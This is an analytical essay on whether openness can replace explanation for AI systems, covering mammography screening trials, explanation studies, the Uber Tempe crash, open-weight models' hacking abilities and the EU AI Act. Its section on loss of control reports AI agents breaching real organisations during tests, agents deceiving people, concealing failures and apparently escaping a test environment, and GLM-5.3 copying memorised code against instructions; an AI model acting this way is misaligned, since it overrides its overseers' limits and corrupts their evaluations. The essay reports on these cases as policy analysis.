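A randomised trial can provide proof that a system works, because it compares what happens to patients with and without it. The largest for AI in cancer screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two methods of reading their mammograms. In the usual method, two radiologists read every image. In the other, a commercial AI system gave each image a risk score, and only one radiologist read those with lower scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical.

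*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, the Lancet) reports the full results. It looks mainly at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include cancers that screening missed, so they are a better test of screening than the number of cancers found. The counts below come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

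| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Telegraph India describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The rate was that much lower in the AI group, but the counts, 82 and 93, are small. A standard calculation from them gives a range from about 35% fewer interval cancers to about 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was about as good as the usual method, and HealthDay (2026) reports that it was. That finding is valuable in a country short of radiologists, because AI also reduced their reading work by 44% in the trial's earlier results.

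In the table, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two years were up, and others might never have made the women ill. Researchers will need to follow the women for longer to find out.

The researchers got these results without anyone explaining why a mammogram received its score. Marks on the image showed radiologists where to look, but not why. MASAI therefore supports London's claim that a trial can justify using an opaque system, at least when radiologists still read every image. It doesn't show that the same software would work elsewhere. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs a radiology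 AI company in India, told the news agency PTI that equipment varies so much across Indian hospitals that an AI system would need new tests there.

A newer trial gives AI a role that doctors can't check as easily. In ScreenTrustMRI, which researchers presented in December 2026, AI picked out women whose mammograms looked clear but whose risk it rated as high. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among these women was less than a fifth as high with an extra MRI scan as without one. A radiologist who sees nothing on the mammogram can't confirm the AI's rating, so this use might fail Chan's spellchecker test. But a mistaken rating leads to an unnecessary scan rather than a refusal of treatment, and the scan shows whether there is anything to treat. The trial shows that MRI helps the women the AI chose, but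 not that the AI chooses better than a simpler method would.

### Do explanations protect the people supervising?

In a 2025 review of the arguments about explainability in medicine, Blackman and a co-author found a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. But a human supervisor is a safeguard only if she can tell when the system is wrong, and explanations are supposed to help her do that.

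*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they also saw an AI model's predictions, half of which the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

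Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations seemed to recover about 2 points of the loss, but the uncertainty ranged from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even at the top of that range, the participants would have been less accurate than without AI. These were written cases, though, and clinicians with a real patient can ask questions or order another test.

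Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explanation methods are unlikely to build justified trust or expose bias in decisions about individual patients, and they would rely on thorough testing instead. A heat map on an X-ray, for example, shows which area mattered to a network, but not what the network detected there. If the map highlights part of a lung, a doctor may assume the network detected the fluid she would look for, when it actually responded to a tube or the edge of a rib.

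The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* gives a stronger warning about explanations than the results of Jabbour and colleagues support. Participants in that study did slightly better with explanations than without, whether or not the model was biased. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi still thinks people should use explanation tools to audit AI systems and catch their flaws, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

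More recent evidence is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviewed research on explanation methods and found that only eight studies, about one in six, had a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a map of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added, but the second increase could be due to chance. In another, 118 people without medical expertise preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. They reported more understanding and trust, but more trust helps only when the model is right.

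*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disagrees with the critics. It accepts that explanations made after the fact only approximate what a black-box system does, but argues that they can still help clinicians understand the system's behavior, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions. The slightly higher averages in the two experiments could reflect a small benefit, which larger trials might confirm, but these results don't support relying on such explanations to protect patients from a faulty model.

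A plain warning may help more than an explanation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Those who were told about the risk of error picked up less of the bias. The diseases, the samples and the AI were all invented, so it is unclear how doctors would respond to warnings they saw many times a week. But a hospital can give a warning without understanding the model's internal workings, as long as somebody has measured where it goes wrong.

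### Reconstructing a death in Tempe

After a death, investigators have to explain a single event, however good the system's average results are. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety operator behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to reconstruct what its software had done.

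| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle in the car's path, but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

The board could explain most of this by how Uber's engineers had designed the system. Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of the object's earlier movement, so it kept losing the information that would have shown Herzberg moving into the car's path. The software also didn't account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The engineers had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

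A camera inside the car showed the operator repeatedly looking down, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The board could reach these conclusions without reading a neural network's weights. It did not need to know why the software had first mistaken Herzberg for a vehicle, because a safer design would have coped with the mistake. The board could work this way because the system ran in stages and recorded a label at each one. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering would leave no such labels, so investigators would have only the images and the car's movements.

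The crash also shows the risk of relying on a person to catch the software's errors, as Uber did. People who watch a system work well for hours tend to stop paying attention. When the alarm sounded, the operator had a fifth of a second to react, too little time for an explanation on a screen to help her.

### Crash counts and written reasons

The main evidence for the safety of Waymo's driverless taxis is how often they crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed study of this in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles in four American cities up to January of that year. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

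The crash figures for human drivers are estimates, since drivers don't report every crash, and readers have reason to be careful with a company's study of itself. But American regulators require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars. The regulators publish these reports, so outsiders can check Waymo's count without seeing its software.

A distance of 56.7 million miles is long enough to show a large reduction in injuries, but not in deaths. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet with no deaths over that distance might still be no safer than people. If deaths happen at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*), which falls below 5% when *rm* is about 3. At the human rate, that means 250 million miles without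 a death. The company will also have changed the software many times over such a distance, and miles driven on earlier versions are weaker evidence about each new one.

Nvidia has taken almost the opposite approach with Alpamayo, a family of driving models announced in January 2026. It published the weights of a model with about 10 billion parameters, along with a simulator and more than 1,700 hours of driving recordings. The model uses the car's camera images to plan a path and writes a short reason for it, for example that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping into the road.

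In a paper on the model, Nvidia's researchers reported that it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult situations than a version that wrote no reasons, and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users in simulation. These results are evidence that writing reasons improves the driving. Further training made the written reasons match the planned movements more often, but that doesn't show the reasons are true. As with the written reasoning of language models, a sentence can fit an action without describing what caused it. A passenger would learn more about her chances of arriving safely from Waymo's crash record than from reasons tested mainly in simulation.

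The model's written reasons could still be useful after a crash. If it had written "road clear" just before hitting a cyclist, investigators would suspect that it had failed to detect him. Because the weights are public, they could test this without the company's help by removing the cyclist from the recorded images and running them through the model again. If the planned path stayed the same, the cyclist had not affected it.

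### What open release would have changed

Singh told the University of Michigan that hospitals need more open-source models, which outsiders can easily test and hospitals can turn off if they prove useless. The other cases support his argument less than the sepsis alarm does.

| Case | What publishing the weights would have changed |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-ray models | Outside testing: researchers could have tested the original networks. Public data already let them build similar ones in about five hours on a single graphics card |
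| Epic's first sepsis model | Outside testing before hospitals adopted it. Readers could also have seen that it used antibiotics as a clue |
| The biased model shown to clinicians | Nothing, because they had to judge its advice while diagnosing a patient |
| MASAI | Nothing in the trial's results, but hospitals with other machines could test the software without the company's permission |
| Uber's test car | Reproduction of the fault by outsiders, but only with the rest of the software and the recordings from that night |
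| Waymo | Nothing in the crash count, but outsiders could try the software on rare situations in simulation |
| Alpamayo | Already open, so outsiders can test it and reproduce its faults. They would still need a record of its crashes on real roads |

Epic's model is the clearest case for openness because it was simple enough to read and hospitals were already relying on it. But Singh's team found the problem without the formula, because Michigan was a customer and had the model's scores and the patients' records. Someone with the formula but no records could have noticed that the model used antibiotics as an input, but not that it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A hospital with both would still have had to test the model against its records, which hundreds of hospitals hadn't done.

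## What risks does open release add, and how large are they?

When a model is openly released, a hospital can test it, but a criminal can also use it to attack the hospital. The developer can't stop him, as the owner of a closed model could try to do. The size of the added risk depends on what the model lets him do that he couldn't already do another way.

### What a developer gives up

Suppose a developer discovers in March that the model it released in January is very good at breaking into hospital networks. The developer can switch off a closed model the same day, but copies of an open model keep working on other people's computers even after the developer deletes its own download page. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The same property protects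 Airbnb, because nobody else can switch off its copies of Qwen.

Open release also keeps the developer from seeing how people use the model. The owner of a closed model may notice that an account keeps probing hospital servers, ban the account, and improve the model's filters. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model can't watch for patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. The developer also can't ensure that the model's text and images carry a hidden mark showing that AI produced them, because anyone running the model can leave the mark out.

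Finally, the developer of an open model can't correct every copy. It can only publish a better version and hope people install it, whereas the owner of a closed model can repair a fault for all its users at once. Products built on the same open model may therefore share a fault and fail together. Users can also create faults by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training. AISI and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, both warn that people who run a model themselves can remove its built-in safeguards at modest cost.

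After an open release, hosting companies can still monitor their customers, and websites that distribute models can take down dangerous versions. Tse and colleagues consider these companies the main remaining point of control, but the companies can't stop someone who has enough hardware to run a model independently.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at 16 bits each, they take up 640 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight 192-gigabyte accelerators. Renting that server would cost about 40 dollars an hour at the price assumed earlier for Kimi K3, which a criminal gang could easily afford. These figures cast doubt on the claim in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable level would take an enormous amount of computing power.

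### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose criminals would break into 200 hospitals next year with the tools they have, and into 230 if a developer published a certain model. The marginal risk of publishing the model is the 30 additional break-ins. If a rival had already published an equally good model, that risk would be close to zero.

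The added risk is hard to measure because nobody can observe what happens both with and without a release. Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. A test of an open model also has to estimate the most a skilled user could get it to do after altering it, which may be much more than the published version will do. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 by adapting open-weight models for misuse and comparing them with other open and closed models.

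Judging each release by its marginal risk can also make a dangerous trend look harmless. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds three break-ins to the previous total, every release looks acceptable, but together they add 30. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each new model.

For cyberattacks, the comparison includes skilled human hackers, existing hacking software, older open models, and closed models that criminals can misuse until someone catches them. Until recently, it did not include any freely available model that could reliably build a sophisticated attack by itself. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its own Claude Mythos Preview was the only model tested that could reliably reach the upper levels of ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave only selected defenders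 access to the model, so an open model with the same ability would give many criminals something they could not get elsewhere.

### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI based the lower figure on 70 short tasks. A data analyst could manage some of them, while others would normally require at least ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure came from longer attacks on simulated networks. One attack, on a network of about 20 machines, had 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

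AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. The networks were also undefended, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. But AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a similar result, though the lag it found varied by model and by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the open model similar to a closed model from four months earlier at hacking, and to one from six months earlier overall. In May CAISI had put another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

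The cost of an attack has fallen too. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large gains in April, and AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match them. About six weeks after this warning, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3.

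### How capable is GLM-5.3?

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Mythos Preview had appeared in April, about four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

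On 29 September, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though it acknowledges that the model can also help defenders. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). That difference could easily be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic test with harder goals, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Tom's Hardware reports that two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

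Anthropic sells access to closed models and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering going public, so it benefits if customers see a cheap open competitor as dangerous. Other testers have checked parts of Anthropic's account.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The tests included ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks built on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench runs each attack the model submits and gives it up to 16 points for what the attack achieves.

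GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points, less than the older GLM-5.2. It had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed how its software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to the model, the average rose to 8.34, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level in eight tasks, Opus 4.8 in one and GLM-5.2 in none. Running all 41 tasks cost about $679. Attackers can adjust their own software in the same way, so a low score on one setup is weak evidence that an open model is safe.

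Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model.

| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
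| CAISI | ExploitBench score, best of three attempts per task | About 61% | Leading US systems: about four months ahead overall in cybersecurity |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench score, one attempt per task | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 32.6% |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks on ExploitBench, in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test |

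The independent tests support Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is much better at building attacks than earlier open models. They don't confirm that it equals Mythos Preview, because neither the Japanese institute nor Irregular compared the two. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 well behind the newer Mythos 5.

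High scores may also partly reflect memorisation. In a separate Irregular test, which asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, the model used memorised code in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. ExploitBench's flaws are public, so the model may have seen some solutions in training. ExploitBench also runs V8 by itself, without the other barriers in a real browser. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Memorisation can't easily explain that result, but Anthropic is its only source.

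### What harm has anyone documented?

Tests show what a model could contribute to an attack, but marginal risk depends on what criminals do with it. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 Google's security researchers confirmed the first known case of criminals using AI to find a software flaw and exploit it before any defender knew of it. The attackers used a "frontier model", which could mean an open or a closed one.

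In August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it act, and open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so these attackers may not have used open weights. The clearest link to open weights comes from the Japanese institute, which mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems, where they don't pay for the computing power.

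These cases don't show how much damage the open models added. The small number of cases also doesn't prove that misuse is rare, because nobody can count the attacks planned with open models on private machines, whereas a company that serves a closed model can count the accounts it bans. Victims may know that someone broke in but not which model the attacker used.

### Software: a race to repair

Like the signatories of the July 2026 letter, Z.ai argued in writing about GLM-5.3 that open models help defenders. According to Axios, Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

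Defenders sometimes need an open model. When Hugging Face tried to investigate a July breach of its systems with closed American models, their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators are hard to tell from intruders because both may ask how the same attack works, and an open model lets either proceed without permission.

Finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders have an advantage if they find it first, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 compares better with Mythos 5 at finding flaws than at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but scored much lower than Mythos 5 on ExploitBench.

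Once a repair is public, however, attackers can study what it fixes and target people who haven't installed it. Anthropic gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined the two flaws into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, but a hospital's old scanner may go months without an update. Cheap models that can build attacks therefore help defenders when software updates quickly, but help attackers when equipment is slow to update.

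Defenders can also get help without open release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before criminals had a similar model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, objects that most defenders could not use Mythos, while attackers could run GLM-5.2 in secret. He expects criminals to start selling one another access to open models, as they already sell stolen passwords. His objection is convincing, but it supports giving more defenders access to closed models as much as it supports publishing the next model's weights.

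### Biology: no quick repair

The argument that openness helps defenders is weaker in biology, because defenders can't send everyone a software update. They have to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and deliver it. To show how long this takes, Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. A better model might shorten the research, but people would still have to build the factories.

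His fear of an attack also assumes that the materials would be widely available. An open model could remove the main obstacle for a great many people at once if that obstacle is knowledge, but it would add much less if the obstacle is laboratory skill or equipment. The evidence on hacking can't settle which is the case. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the four-to-seven-month lag it found may not apply to biology.

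Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Tse and colleagues mention requiring companies that make DNA to check the sequences their customers order. If such checks were reliable, publishing a model would add less risk, because the attacker would still need to get the DNA. The checks would have to be in place before the release, whereas software companies can repair many flaws afterwards.

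### What closed models did in July

Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026). Hugging Face later investigated this breach with GLM-5.2. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest cases dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

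OpenAI still had all the control that a developer gives up by releasing a model openly. It was running the agents itself and could monitor them. Yet *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) says that OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that the agents had probably carried it out. Monitoring helps only if someone is looking for the right thing. But once OpenAI knew, it could contain the agents, whereas if a criminal had been running an open model, its developer would have had no way to intervene.

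These incidents are evidence against the simple view that closed models are safe and open ones are dangerous. They don't show that OpenAI would have made anyone safer by publishing the models, because the danger came from giving capable agents too much freedom, and publication would have let many more people do the same.

### Ways to reduce the risk before release

A developer can do little after publishing a model, so most useful precautions have to come earlier. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. Access to the most capable American models for security work is more restricted. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access, with no planned end to the restriction.

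A delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the model, but two weeks is very little. If Z.ai's partners had found 1,000 serious flaws on the first day, the maintainers would have had to repair more than 70 a day to finish before the release, and users would still have had to install the repairs. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people use or modify the published model. It did have some control over how dangerous the model was, since Axios reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having the model practise.

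Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences. Safety training suppresses dangerous knowledge that a model already has, and later training can undo that. Filtering the data prevents the model from learning the material in the first place. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers tried to make safe after training, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks.

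Filtering training data doesn't stop a user from giving the model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a search engine. Researchers also don't yet know which texts produce which abilities. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out specialised papers on dangerous viruses without making the model less useful for everyday tasks. Writing and repairing software requires knowledge of how software fails, and much of that knowledge is also useful for attacking it.

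Modular training would let a developer keep a dangerous ability without publishing it. During the first stage of training, the developer directs that ability into a separate part of the model. It could then remove that part, publish the rest, and give the complete model to approved laboratories. Amodei cites research on this by Anthropic and AE Studio as promising. So far, researchers have demonstrated the method only in small models, according to Tse and colleagues. They would also need to show that users can't easily teach the published part what the developer removed.

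Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, gives developers a procedure for deciding whether to publish at all. It asks them to consider:

- where people will use the model, and with what oversight;
- who might misuse it, and with what resources;
- what a skilled user could make it do after altering it;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

The developer should weigh all four together and place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model in full, but should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one. An open model has fewer controls around it than a closed one, so an ability should count as dangerous at a lower level. One skilled team can also alter a model and pass it on to people who couldn't have altered it, so the developer can't assume that only experts will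 misuse it.

The framework is stricter than a promise to publish, but it relies on an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor. Two careful developers could therefore place the same model in different zones, and one that wants to sell more hosting has a reason to choose the green zone. Z.ai has this incentive, and it co-wrote the framework, which presents GLM-5.3's delay as an example of good practice.

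### Does openness increase the risk of losing control?

The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely than closed release does. They would add loss of control to the framework if such evidence appeared.

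The incidents of 2026 give them some support. The best-known cases of agents acting outside their limits involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models. The Straits Times reports that Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which Chinese-powered agents deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. It also reports that there was no evidence of such an agent independently escaping its operators' control. That last claim may be too strong, because *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions independent researchers who found an agent, apparently running on the open-weight Kimi K3, escaping a test environment.

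Amodei, by contrast, worries that powerful models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and considers open models a higher risk because nobody can withdraw them. Irregular found a mild example in GLM-5.3, which repeatedly copied code from memory to reach the right answer after testers had told it not to. If Z.ai corrects this behavior in its next version, existing copies of the old version will still have it.

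Tse and colleagues discuss how often control fails, while Amodei is concerned with what anyone can do afterwards. A closed model may be just as likely to misbehave, but its owner can shut down every copy it runs. The past year's incidents can't show how much this ability matters, because owners could still stop the agents involved in the worst ones. The framework notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a developer could publish a model that behaved well in every test and learn of its misbehaviour only after thousands of people had copies.

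## Does the law accept openness in place of an explanation?

Under European law, a developer that publishes a model's weights is exempt from some documentation requirements, but a hospital that uses the model owes its patients the same explanation it would for a closed model. American law gives patients no general right to an explanation, and policy disputes in Washington over open weights are mostly about China and security.

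### What an open licence excuses in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A general-purpose model, such as Kimi K3, can do many kinds of work. A system is something people put to use, such as a hospital's tool for rationing a drug, and it may have a general-purpose model inside it. Since August 2025, Article 53 has given the developers of general-purpose models four duties:

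- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and show it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers from the duties to document their model and inform other companies if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on using the model, under a licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it. These conditions are less strict than the Open Source Initiative's definition, since the developer can keep its training code private. Developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, because open release may reveal little about that data.

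The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or widely used that they could cause harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that being transparent and openly licensed isn't a sufficient reason to exempt these models from the duties. Their developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

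The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so it would reach the threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 16 trillion. The largest K2-Horizon model learned from about 17 trillion, so K3 has probably crossed the line. Its licence may disqualify it anyway, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement.

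The larger Olmo 3 model would have to be trained on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and it has a standard open-source licence, so it should qualify for the exemption. But the Allen Institute already publishes most of what the documentation would contain. The exemption matters more to a developer that publishes a small model's weights and keeps its test results private, because that developer owes the authorities less documentation than a closed competitor does. Under this exemption, the law accepts openness in place of documentation, but not in place of the explanation of a decision.

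### Why high-risk systems stay covered

Article 2(12) contains a broader exemption for open-source systems. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act doesn't apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The exemption also doesn't cover prohibited practices or systems with special disclosure duties, such as chatbots.

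The Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its use, and an open licence doesn't reduce the harm a wrong decision can do to a patient. If the open-source exemption covered high-risk systems, a company could avoid the safety rules by publishing its product. The rules also apply to a hospital that builds its own rationing tool from a free model and puts it into service under its own name, because the Act treats the hospital as the tool's provider, with the duties of a manufacturer.

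A medical system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services and sorting emergency patients by urgency, so it could cover a public hospital's rationing tool. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. A system regulated as a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which would normally be true of software that reads mammograms.

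Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. The accompanying instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

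Neither article requires anyone to trace a decision through the model's weights, and neither gives the patient anything directly. A provider could probably comply by supplying a neural network with good instructions and a stop button. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could also reject the AI's advice, but the biased model made them less accurate.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a patient can ask the hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision rests on the output of an Annex III system and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or rights. It can still apply if a doctor made the final choice.

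This right doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, so a woman couldn't use it if an AI-supported mammogram missed her cancer. Even where it applies, the patient might learn from an account of the system's "role" that the model advised refusal, but not why. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge the decision effectively. The hospital would then also have to give the reason for the model's advice.

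### The dates after the Omnibus

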